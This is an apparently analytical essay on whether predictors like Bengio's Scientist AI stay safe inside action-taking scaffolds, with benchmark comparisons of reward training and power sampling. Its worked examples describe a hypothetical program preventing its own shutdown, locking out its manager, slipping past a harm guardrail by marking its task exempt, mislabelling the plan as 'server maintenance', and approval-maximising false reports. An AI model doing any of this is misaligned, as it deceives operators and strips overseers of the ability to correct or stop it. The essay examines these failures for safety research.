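**Imitating the search.** Developers run the slow search on many cases, record the action it selects in each, and train a network by log loss to predict that action. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go partly by training a network to predict the moves its search favoured, then searching again with the improved network. The training data contain situations and actions but no scores, so the training looks like ordinary prediction.

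The network also learns the search's mistakes. With 100 proposals, at least one is usually the false log entry, and the search picks it. If developers repeat the procedure with the new policy as the source of proposals, the entry becomes even more common. Developers can limit how much more common any action becomes by stopping after one round and keeping the search small. In the example, imitating a search over ten proposals gives the best actual results of the methods in the table.

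**Raising predicted success by gradient.** The policy generates an action, the predictor scores it, and the software applies the policy-gradient update with *q̂* in place of the grader's score *R*. The update works the same way wherever the score comes from, and chatbot developers already take *R* from learned reward models. Those models predict approval. Predicting outcomes instead changes what the policy learns to pursue, but it is still training on reward. The optimizer's curse now affects the policy's weights, and training continues until the policy marks the log every time.

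An honest predictor would be a better source of reward than most. A human rater who reads the log might believe the entry, while a predictor that models causes would predict that the flaw stays open. If the score is a forecast of what is true, the policy also can't raise it by tampering with a sensor. These advantages hold only while the forecasts are right about the actions the policy finds. Checking the policy's output with the same predictor doesn't help, because the predictor that rewarded the log entry would also approve it. Another problem, as Bengio points out, is that a system trained by reinforcement continues after training to behave as if rewards were still coming.

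The three meanings of "without reward" give different verdicts on these methods:

| Training method | No reward anywhere | Reward only as something to predict | No selection for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling in proportion, fitted by log loss to weighted examples | no | yes | arguable |
| Sampling in proportion, fitted by scoring the policy's own actions | no | no | no |
| Imitating the search | yes | yes | no |
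| Raising predicted success by gradient | no | no | no |

Training a network to imitate a search's choices meets the two less important conditions but fails the one the safety argument depends on. The search chose actions for their predicted results, and training copied that selection into the network's weights. When a network is trained with log loss and then sampled, whether it meets the conditions depends on what it is used for. A network that reports how likely each action is, given success, is making a prediction, but those probabilities become a policy when a scaffold samples actions from them.

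Consequence-invariance rules out training signals based on consequences, including those the predictor has only forecast. A separate policy network could be trained on such signals without changing the predictor, but in Bengio's plan for an agent, the policy and the harm estimates share one network. A signal that rewards predicted success would therefore also change the weights that estimate harm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the policy part deals with the "probability of actions", which suggests that he wants to train it as a kind of posterior rather than with rewards. A safety proof for the agent would have to show, as one of its main steps, that this keeps the harm estimates neutral.

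### Records from one version train the next

Developers of a system that acts will want to use the data it produces. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could learn from records of any agent's actions and their consequences. He compared this to model-based reinforcement learning, which learns how the world responds and then plans with that knowledge. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that consequence-invariance rules out methods such as model-based planning, because they optimise anticipated future performance. The two statements are compatible if the network learns only how the world responds and the scaffold does all the planning.

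In the log example, such records would help a lot, but only if somebody runs outside scans. If the program marks 100 flaws as closed and the scans find that only 10 are, the next predictor should lower its estimate from 0.95 to about 0.10. If the program's own log is the only source, contextualization turns each entry into "the program logged the flaw as closed". The next predictor then has no measurement that contradicts the old estimate, although it may learn from other evidence that the log is unreliable.

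The effect of training on the records depends on which ones developers keep. If they add every run, including the failures, the next predictor learns more about what the actions do. If they keep only the successful runs and train a policy on them, they repeat success conditioning, which selects for results as reward training does, only more slowly. A company could do this unintentionally, for example by deleting failed runs as low-quality data.

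Bengio and colleagues allow deployment records to be used only in a later training run, so no update rewards a predictor for changing the data its successor will see. The predictor can still change those data by accident. Clinics that follow its advice stop trying other repairs, and its forecasts can settle at one of several self-consistent values, as in the bank example.

The time between training runs may also shrink. Bengio said that Scientist AI would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from what it observes, but that it could benefit from research on continual learning, which aims to let a model update its weights as new information arrives. A predictor that updated every hour on the results of its own advice would be close to the on-policy feedback that the safety paper excludes. Developers could still train it by log loss on every outcome, good or bad, but they would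 have much less time to notice if something in the process had begun to favour certain results.

### Forecasting what people will approve of

All these designs need a stated objective, and people state objectives badly. The manager who wanted the flaw closed without losing any bookings didn't mention patients' privacy. In one variant, the scaffold has no stated objective and instead queries the predictor for the action people will judge best in hindsight. The predictor would be trained on ordinary questions and answers, and its predictions about people would account for concerns that nobody listed. The argument for this variant is that doing what we will later endorse should be no more dangerous than making the decision ourselves.

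An action can change the judgment used to evaluate it. Suppose the model predicts a 0.85 probability that the clinic's staff would judge the patch best, but 0.95 for a false report that everything is fixed, because the staff would believe it. A scaffold that maximises predicted approval would send the false report. Predicting the staff's judgment a year later helps if the truth comes out by then, but it still favours lies that go undetected for longer.

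The scaffold could instead query the model with "which action will people judge best?" and carry out the most likely answer, without comparing how much approval each action would get. This removes the deliberate search for approval, but the scaffold may still act dishonestly. If the model predicts that the scaffold will send the false report, it should also predict that the staff will believe it, which makes "the false report" the correct answer, just as "the patch" is correct if it predicts that the scaffold will install the patch. A model that predicts neither action might in effect maximise approval by comparing how much each would get. Developers could add training examples in which the honest action is the right answer, and have people and several earlier versions of the model vet them. The method would then rely on a limited set of examples to teach honesty in situations that nobody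 foresaw.

In 2014, Paul Christiano, who later helped pose the ELK problem, proposed a safer judge. His *approval-directed agent* takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. The overseer in this forecast judges the proposal without living through its consequences, so the staff's later belief in the false report doesn't raise its rating. An overseer who understands that the report is false would rate it badly. Likewise, the agent would resist correction only if the overseer approved of it.

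But an overseer can approve only of what they understand. If a plan is dangerous because of details that no person would notice even after long thought, the predicted rating is high and the agent goes ahead. A brilliant plan that looks foolish to the overseer gets a low rating, so the method also limits what the agent can achieve. Christiano replied that other AI systems, including earlier approval-directed agents, could help the overseer judge plans they couldn't judge alone. This works only if the helpers are honest and can explain what they know, which is the problem that a predictor like Scientist AI is meant to solve. Nothing about predicted approval prevents developers from using it as a reward, either. If they use it to train a policy with gradient updates instead of to search for actions at run time, they are doing almost exactly what chatbot developers do with reward models.

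## Is the assembled system an agent?

The scaffolds described so far book couriers, repair computers and forecast what people will approve of, but their predictors have learned only to give accurate probabilities. Whether such a system is an agent depends partly on which parts one counts as the system. In the clinic's case, the system could be the predictor alone, the predictor plus the few lines of code that pick the highest value, or the full loop that acts, records the result and chooses again.

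### Three tests for agency

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system agentic to the extent that it has affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and argue that removing any one of them greatly reduces the risk. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained with log loss has no such preference, but it would have one if its training gave a particular class double weight. By this standard, the clinic's predictor is intelligent but prefers no outcome and can only output a number. The code that picks the highest value adds a preference, and the loop lets the system act on it repeatedly.

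*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would behave differently if it knew its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A mouse that walks right because the cheese is usually there does count as one, because it would learn to walk left if someone moved the cheese.

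Applying the test to the predictor requires changing how its answers are used, not just the facts they describe. Suppose a bug makes the clinic's program book the courier with the lowest number. A forecaster that wanted the vaccine to arrive would reverse its numbers once it knew about the bug. An honest predictor would still answer 0.88, 0.81 and 0.62, so it fails the test for having any goal about the shipment.

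The predictor and the code together pass the test for agency. If the manager adds to the question that the road is closed, the predictor's number for the road courier drops and the program books something else. The clinic's program adapts without retraining because it works out the consequences afresh each time, which makes it more clearly an agent than many reward-trained systems. Kenton and colleagues note that a policy learned from reward is usually frozen after training and no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do. They therefore count the training process as part of the agent, just as a thermostat is an agent only together with the designers who would have built it differently for a different heater.

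One of Kenton and colleagues' examples, an actor-critic system, closely resembles a predictor with a maximising step. A critic predicts the reward of each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only to be accurate, and the actor aims only to follow the critic's predictions. A diagram that treats the critic as the sole agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues call this incorrect, because the two parts together do try to influence it.

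They reach a similar conclusion about a proposal to make recommendation systems safer by maximising the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. This is meant to remove the system's incentive to change people's opinions. But if developers fit the model to past behaviour, a change in how people respond to content would change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. By the causal test, the system may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, so replacing actual clicks with predicted ones isn't enough by itself to prevent this.

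The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is more permissive. On his view, people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. For one decision with *k* options, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\tfrac1k\Big],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}$$

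where *U* is the supposed goal, *s* the situation and β how reliably the system pursues the goal. The formula measures how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. A mouse that walks towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. The clinic's program, which always books the best of three couriers, scores ln 3, or about 1.1. Twenty such decisions in a loop would score about 22, because a longer series of good choices is stronger evidence of a goal.

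The same measure can compare two explanations of the predictor's behaviour. Suppose it gives its three answers in whole percentages, which allows about a million combinations. Assuming that it aims at accuracy lets us predict all three numbers, for a score of 13.8, while assuming that it aims to get the vaccine delivered lets us predict only which number is highest, for a score of about 1.1. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it doesn't affect, so the second score is zero if nobody acts on the answers.

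| System | LawZero's components | Causal test | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone, after training | intelligence only | not an agent | aims at accuracy |
| Predictor and maximising step | adds goal-directedness | agent, if someone acts on its choice | aims at the instructed objective |
| Full loop | all three | agent | aims at the instructed objective |
| Frozen reward-trained policy with tools | all three | agent only together with its training | aims at whatever goal best predicts it |

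The three tests agree that the full loop is an agent, but they disagree about whether pursuing accuracy makes a system an agent. By the causal test, the predictor together with its training process is also an agent, because developers who changed the scoring rule would get different answers. Its goal would be a good score. Fornasiere and colleagues don't count wanting a good score as a preference about the world, which is reasonable as long as the predictor trains on a fixed archive.

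*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that no test can avoid choices of this kind. Nearly every system that turns inputs into outputs can be described as pursuing some goal, and whether the description is meaningful depends on a reference point that the paper calls arbitrary. For safety, though, a boundary that includes the line of code that picks the action is better than one that leaves it out, because that line is the reason the action happens.

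### The plan that scores highest

A system can be dangerous whether or not it qualifies as an agent. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that a program that only displays plans still needs many of the same parts as one that acts. It has to represent what the user wants, model the world, search a vast number of plans and explain the one it found. The instruction to "just make suggestions" doesn't specify what the search optimises, however safe it sounds. People also often couldn't check the result. If the program proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they would have to rely on its prediction of how the protein folds. On this argument, the highest-scoring plan can be dangerous regardless of any goals the predictor has.

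Suppose an office tells its program to deliver a report by nine on Monday morning, but technicians have scheduled a shutdown of the program's server for Sunday night. If the program just writes and sends the report, the predictor estimates a 90% chance of success, a 3% chance that the writing runs late and the shutdown interrupts it, and a 7% chance that something else goes wrong. If the program also prevents the shutdown, the estimated chance of success is 93%. The code compares the two chances of success and chooses the plan that prevents the shutdown.

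Neither the predictor nor the code values survival, and both of the predictor's answers are correct. Kenton and colleagues test whether a system values something for its own sake by cutting the link between that thing and its effects, then checking whether the system still responds to it. If a second server would send the report anyway, preventing the shutdown would no longer raise the probability of success, and the program would have no basis for choosing it. Staying on is therefore an instrumental goal, useful only for delivering the report.

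The economist Caplan (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's summary of the general idea, that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". It only has to pursue a goal for which people, or things they care about, are useful or in the way. Caplan agrees that AIs are not automatically nice but finds much of the argument too full of jargon to judge. The report example can be explained without jargon, because the program only has to compute that 0.93 is greater than 0.90.

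Some language models already resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues cite *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). Training on human text and on reward could also have contributed to this behaviour, so the behaviour isn't direct evidence about scaffolds. In the report example, shutdown resistance requires neither kind of training.

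The office could subtract a penalty for interfering with a shutdown. If the report is worth 1,000 euros, preventing the shutdown gains 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 euros on average, so a penalty of 50 euros outweighs it. But if the report is worth a million euros, the gain is 30,000 euros, and the program would prevent the shutdown despite the penalty. A fixed penalty therefore fails once the task is valuable enough. A ban doesn't have this weakness, but someone has to define what counts as interfering.

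A narrow search makes the problem less likely. Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans that a language model proposes includes preventing the shutdown. The chance that at least one such plan is among the proposals is about 1% if the scaffold considers ten of them, but more than 99% if it considers 5,000. The scaffold can therefore behave well in every small test and still choose such a plan when its owner runs a larger search.

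### Why staying on helps with so many goals

For a program that can also do nothing, being on is at least as useful as being off:

$$V(\text{stay on})=\max\{V(\text{do nothing}),V(b_1),V(b_2),\dots\}\ \ge\ V(\text{do nothing})=V(\text{shut down})$$

Here *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the other things the program could do if it stayed on. The inequality holds for every objective that gives no value to the shutdown itself, as long as preventing the shutdown doesn't itself lower the score and nobody reacts. Most instructions people type set such an objective, because someone who wants a report rarely thinks to mention the server. If technicians would notice the interference and cancel the project, a good predictor would predict this, and the plan to prevent the shutdown might no longer score highest.

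Bengio and colleagues cite *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, among the theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking follow from almost any goal. As a simple example, suppose that shutting down leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the program choose among four others. If every ranking of the five outcomes is equally likely, each outcome has a one-in-five chance of coming first, so the best plan requires staying on 80% of the time. With 99 outcomes that require staying on, the figure is 99%. Turner and colleagues' theorems extend this kind of symmetry argument to decision problems with many steps.

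This counting argument treats all goals as equally likely, but users don't choose their objectives at random. They can ask for a report "by Sunday noon, then shut down as scheduled", which makes shutdown part of the best outcome. The argument is also about optimal plans, and a scaffold that picks at random from the best tenth of ordinary proposals isn't searching for the optimum. Finally, the office's program can't prevent a shutdown if it has no access to the server's controls and can't influence anyone who does.

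The scaffold's goal is also known, unlike a reward-trained system's, so its owner can predict much better whether staying switched on would help the scaffold achieve that goal. The owner can even ask the predictor this before running the scaffold.

### Can anything stop the plan?

The scaffold's most attractive feature is that its goal is visible and replaceable. Anyone can read the instruction, but an instruction to deliver a report by Monday contains nothing about the server. The search derived the step of interfering with the server's shutdown, so an auditor has to read the plan as well as the goal. Once someone notices the step, the office can add a line that forbids interfering with shutdowns, and the program follows it on the next run without retraining.

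Replacing the goal is easy only while the program doesn't prevent it. Suppose two of the seven remaining percentage points of failure come from the manager giving the program a different job on Sunday. A plan that prevents the shutdown and also locks the manager out would then succeed with probability 0.95. The program is therefore more likely to fulfill its current instruction if nobody can change that instruction, so it must not be able to control who can change it.

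The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a mitigation against strategies that require memory. But a system can pursue a goal without remembering it. A chess program that sees only the current position still plays towards checkmate, because the position and the rules are enough to find the next good move. Similarly, a scaffold that queries the predictor about the same report every ten minutes will keep working towards that report. A single answer can also contain a plan that takes weeks to carry out. The lack of memory does help when the task ends, because nothing in the predictor carries the goal over to the next user.

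A harm threshold blocks the crude version of the plan. One of the harmful events that Bengio and colleagues suggest is escape from human oversight, meaning that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Their examples include copying the system's weights to an outside server and persuading operators to disable monitoring. Suppose the office uses this definition with a threshold of 0.5 on the rise in log-odds. The predictor gives these invented answers:

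| Plan | Report delivered | Escape from oversight | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and send the report | 0.900 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Also cancel the shutdown | 0.930 | 0.6000 | 7.31 |
| Also mark the task as exempt from shutdowns | 0.925 | 0.0015 | 0.41 |
| Also ask the technicians to wait an hour | 0.920 | 0.0011 | 0.10 |

The guardrail rejects the plan to cancel the shutdown, so the program marks its own task as exempt. This has almost the same effect, but the predictor assigns a low probability to people calling it an escape. The search has found a gap in the definition of "escape", and it will tend to find any others, because plans that use these gaps keep most of the benefit of the forbidden plan.

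Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define, and that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They say the definition doesn't have to be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the predictor. That is a fair answer for a predictor that responds to ordinary questions. But a maximising step behind the same guardrail puts the definition under the optimisation pressure that they say it may not withstand.

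Their design partly remedies this, since the predictor can consider several readings of the definition at once. If it gives even a 1% chance that an exemption counts as an escape, the log-odds rise by about 2.5 and the guardrail blocks the plan. But the same caution can block harmless actions. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a polite request counts as an escape would be enough to stop the program from asking the technicians to wait. When the shutdown of a powerful system is at stake, it is probably better to block too much than too little, though an office would soon be tempted to raise the threshold.

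The last safeguard is to have a person decide. The program then only displays the plan, as Karnofsky proposed, and the manager can reject it. How much protection this gives depends on what the program maximises. If it maximises the probability that the report arrives, it will also take into account whether the manager says yes:

| Plan as the manager sees it | Manager approves | Works if approved | Report delivered |
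|---|---|---|---|
| Write and send the report | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.873 |
| Prevent the shutdown, clearly described | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.558 |
| Prevent the shutdown, described as "server maintenance" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.884 |

The program displays the misleading description because the code chose the words for their effect on the manager, even though the predictor did not distort any of the probabilities behind it. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of failure in his reply. He argued that a program also has to optimise how it explains a plan, and that this can go wrong whether it optimises for the user's satisfaction or for a good result. The designer can avoid the failure in this example by asking how well each plan works *if approved*, having a separate component write the descriptions, and having the predictor check them for accuracy.

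The manager can also ask an honest predictor for the probability that any step in a 200-step plan makes the server harder to shut down, which a plain list of plans would not provide. This answers much of the objection that people can't check complicated plans. They still have to think of the right question and keep asking after the first hundred plans turn out to be fine.

### Predicting an agent and simulating one

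The probability that the report arrives depends on what technicians, managers and perhaps other AI systems will do. To predict an agent very well, a model may have to simulate the agent's reasoning, and doing this in enough detail looks like running a copy of the agent.

In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model that predicts an agent's actions under every possible series of observations from one that predicts only what happens when the agent interacts with its actual environment. A complete model of the first kind could stand in for the agent, while the second kind can be much simpler. Their example applies the same distinction to models of the environment. A full model needs infinitely many states, but a model limited to what occurs under one simple controller needs only finitely many.

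A forecast that a rival company will raise its prices next month may require only a rough idea of how its managers think. To choose between 100 plans, a scaffold needs forecasts of how the managers would respond to each one, including moves that nobody has ever made. These forecasts are harder, and they push the predictor towards a model that could make decisions in the managers' place.

Such a model becomes dangerous when its choices reach the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, considers how this could happen with language models. Suppose someone asks a model to write out a plan from 2035 that ended an energy shortage. Say that 5% of plans on the subject would come from an AI with hidden goals, and that such an AI is 20 times as likely as other authors to write one that good. Then

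$$P(\text{hidden goals}\mid\text{excellent plan})=\frac{0.05\times20}{0.05\times20+0.95}\approx0.51$$

About half the time, an accurate model would write what an AI with hidden goals would have written, including any steps that serve those goals. The better the requested plan, the more likely the model is to simulate a very capable author. The model has no goals of its own here, but a reader who follows the plan is carrying out the simulated author's goals.

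The predictor in LawZero's Scientist AI judges statements about agents instead of continuing their text. Bengio and colleagues argue that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being one, because updating on data gives it no objective for its own outputs. If a malicious agent were the best explanation of the data, users could find this out by asking for the explanation. The posterior would also assign high probability to the harm this agent might do, which would make the guardrail stricter.

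This argument is convincing for a predictor that comes close to the posterior. A simulated agent that can only change a correct 0.90 to 0.93 has very little influence, and using it would make the answer wrong. The argument is weaker when a scaffold queries the predictor for what some expert would do next and then does it. Even if the prediction is perfectly accurate, the scaffold is then acting as that expert, with whatever goals the expert has. Predicting what would happen if the program carried out a given plan is safer, because the answer doesn't depend on who would have written the plan.

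The component that proposes plans is still a weak point. If it is an ordinary language model, it may simulate any kind of author when it writes a plan. The predictor would then have to recognise the harmful steps even if the simulated author had designed them to look harmless.

### Goals that nobody chose

The office's program is an agent by all three tests, but its final goal is the one the manager typed. Conversely, a language model with no tools would not be much of an agent, even if it had picked up a goal that nobody chose, such as survival, from human text. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with such unchosen goals. They trace the danger of misaligned AI to *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers did not specify and may not be able to detect in the system's stated outputs.

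Preventing the shutdown fits the first half of that definition, because nobody asked for it. But people can detect it, since the step is in the plan and they can see from the predictor's numbers why it is there. If the manager changes the objective to "shut down in good order on Sunday", the same program will help the technicians instead. A network that had learned to value staying on for its own sake might not help them, and might hide this until resisting was likely to succeed.

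This difference makes the scaffold easier to correct between tasks, but no safer during a task, when an instrumental goal can do as much damage as a final one. The difference also shrinks as the objective becomes more open-ended. A program that has to deliver one report has no use for the server after Monday, but if it has to maximise the office's income for as long as possible, the server is always useful and the instrumental goal never lapses.

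A network that developers train to imitate the program's choices might learn to prevent shutdowns even when this no longer helps with the task. The predictor's weights might also contain an optimiser, which inspecting the scaffold's code would not reveal.

### Harmful instructions

A system that faithfully pursues whatever objective it receives will also pursue a harmful one. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover misuse or the possibility that someone designs the prior or the data to steer the predictor. They state in their abstract that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor in an agentic system.

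The features that make the scaffold correctable also make it easy to misuse. Its goal is a line of text that the next user can replace. Its guardrail is code around the predictor, so anyone who has a copy of the predictor and controls that code can delete the guardrail or reverse it. The guardrail works well only if the predictor is good at estimating which actions would cause a given harm, and a reversed guardrail would use those estimates to pick the action most likely to cause that harm. Keeping the predictor's weights secure is therefore part of the safety case, even if the predictor is entirely honest.

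Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access will have to be restricted and regulated. For a public version, they are optimistic that two rules might be enough. Users could only ask about facts, and couldn't ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A second copy of the system would estimate how much harm an answer might do and filter out dangerous questions.

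The rule about agents is both too narrow and too broad. A user can leave out the chemist and ask whether a particular procedure produces the drug, which is a question about chemistry. The rule would also forbid the clinic from asking whether a courier company will deliver on time, since the company consists of people. Most of the protection would have to come from the harm filter. If strictly enforced, the rule would prevent most scaffolds from working, because few plans succeed without other people's cooperation.

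A filter of this kind judges each question separately, so it can miss a harmful project made up of innocent questions. Someone who wants to cut off a town's water could ask separately about pumps, staffing and repair times, and combine the answers in their own code. The filter could catch this if it saw the user's whole history, but not if the user spread the questions over several accounts. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. A government running its own copy could define harm as unrest and use an honest predictor to find the protests most likely to succeed, so it can stop them first.

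## How well prediction without reward training performs

Limiting who may use a predictor matters only if people want to use it, which depends on how well it performs compared with agents trained on reward. The writer Gwern Branwen expects it to do worse, arguing in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems trained to act will outperform systems that only advise, both at getting things done and at understanding the world.

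### Why acting might beat advising

One argument for removing human approval is speed. If a person has to approve every trade and the approval takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. More generally, if the person takes a fraction *h* of the total time, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*. The faster the program gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person. A person can also reduce accuracy. In chess, strong players once improved on the computer's moves, but from about 2007, teams of people and computers increasingly lost because of the person's mistakes.

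Gwern's other reason is that a system becomes more intelligent by acting, because it can choose what data to collect, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Suppose engineers want to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a sensor fails. If they only have records of tests at random temperatures, they need roughly a thousand to locate the limit to within a degree or two. A system that picks each test can halve the range every time, so it needs about ten.

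Some useful data can only be collected by acting. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. An archive of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a predictor trained on it couldn't learn what a grip requires. An agent can collect the missing data by trying its best guess, seeing what happens and trying again.

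The essay also gives what Gwern calls a trivial proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It compares only performance and leaves out the goals an agent might pick up in training.

Much of Gwern's argument doesn't count against a predictor inside a scaffold. The scaffold can book couriers without waiting for a person, and it can pick the next sensor test by information gain without any reward. Choosing training examples or network settings is also a much narrower task than running a business. The argument is most convincing for tasks where nobody has yet recorded which actions work.

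### Many attempts against one

Mathematics allows a fairly clean test, because a program can check the answers and researchers can compare the same model before and after reward training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how many problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, a score called pass@*k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the score for one problem is

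$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. A reward-trained model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. The original model, before reward training, solves the first 5% of the time and the second 1% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the reward-trained model averages 30% and the original averages 3%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the reward-trained model averages 50% and the original averages 96%.

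On every benchmark Yue and colleagues tried, the reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a science and maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the solutions to some of the hardest problems to rule out lucky guesses. Of 25 very hard school-maths questions that the original model answered correctly, it produced at least one sound solution for 24.

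For mathematics, the original models had no reward training. For programming and images, the original models had already had further training after pretraining, and one had learned from the outputs of a reward-trained reasoning model. The programming and image results therefore don't show what pretraining alone can do.

A 2026 experiment found a smaller effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and a 4-billion-parameter model with no reward training of its own. They compared it with a version that they had trained on reward:

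| Attempts per problem | Pretrained model | Reward-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Here the pretrained model matches the reward-trained model only when given 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not add new ones. They limited this conclusion to the training methods of the time, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can enable a model to find solutions it could not produce before.

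A correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if the program can identify it. A programmer with good automatic tests can run them on each attempt, so a pretrained model may be enough. But reward training would have used the same tests, and the model now has to generate hundreds of attempts at every question. Without an automatic checker, the program has to rely on a learned score, and choosing the highest-scoring answer from many can lower accuracy.

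### Sampling more cleverly

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do without both the checker and the reward training. They observed that reward-trained models mostly write texts to which the original model already gave a high probability. So they sampled from the original model in a way that favours such texts, by raising the probability *p* of each complete text *x* to a power α:

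$$p_\alpha(x)\propto p(x)^\alpha$$

The experiments used α = 4. Many chatbots lower the temperature, which looks similar but sharpens the choice of one word at a time. Suppose a model can write three solutions to a problem. One begins with "Let" and has probability 0.4, and the other two begin with "Since" and have probability 0.3 each. Ordinary sampling begins with "Since" 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to match α = 4 raises this to 84%, because it raises the probabilities of the first words to the fourth power, and 0.6⁴ is much larger than 0.4⁴. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power. This gives 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for "Let" and 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 for "Since", so it begins with "Let", the start of the most probable solution, 61% of the time.

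Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so the method approximates the target by repeated rewriting. The program writes a block of 192 tokens (words or parts of words), picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything from there. It keeps the new version *x′* with probability

$$A=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

where *q*(*x′* | *x*) is the chance of proposing *x′* when the current text is *x*. It does this ten times before adding the next block.

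Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test on newer models. The table gives single-answer accuracy from both studies. MATH-500 has 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval has 164 programming tasks.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Lower temperature | Power sampling | Reward-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
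| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | – | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | – | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | – | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

In the first row, power sampling achieves 87% of the gain from reward training, but lowering the temperature alone achieves two-thirds of that gain. Zhang and colleagues measured from a lower-temperature baseline, which partly explains why power sampling looks so much weaker in their study. On MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the reward-training gain for three models. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

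The programming result shows that power sampling carries over well to another subject, but not that it beats reward training for programming, because the reward-trained version was trained only on mathematics. Power sampling's largest lead over reward training in the paper, almost 60 points on HumanEval, is with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. This model had been instruction-tuned as well as pretrained, and reward training on mathematics had lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

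Power sampling also takes a lot of compute. For answers averaging 679 tokens, Karan and Du calculated that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so with the same settings it would be about 88 for answers ten times as long. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), power sampling took more than four hours per question on an 8-billion-parameter model and did not finish. Sampling 32 answers and taking the most common one, a much simpler method, did best on MATH-500.

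*Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. It develops many partial answers at once and regularly replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that this method doesn't really sample from the power distribution. In a test with 64 partial answers, a handful soon carried nearly all the weight, and the final answers had only six different beginnings among them. Simply keeping the most probable partial answers gave most of the benefit.

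To find out whether the power distribution is worth aiming at, Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match it, using a policy gradient with the reward

$$r(x)=\beta(\alpha-1)\log p(x)$$

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. This experiment is an odd case for the idea of avoiding reward. It is reward training in the literal sense, but the reward is only the original model's own probability for the text, so it doesn't favour any effect on the world.

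### A few decisive words

Zhang and colleagues also investigated where the advantage of reward training comes from. They generated text with the pretrained version of the 4-billion-parameter model while running the reward-trained version alongside it. Whenever the two versions had different top choices for the next token, they used the reward-trained version's choice. These substitutions, made at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME.

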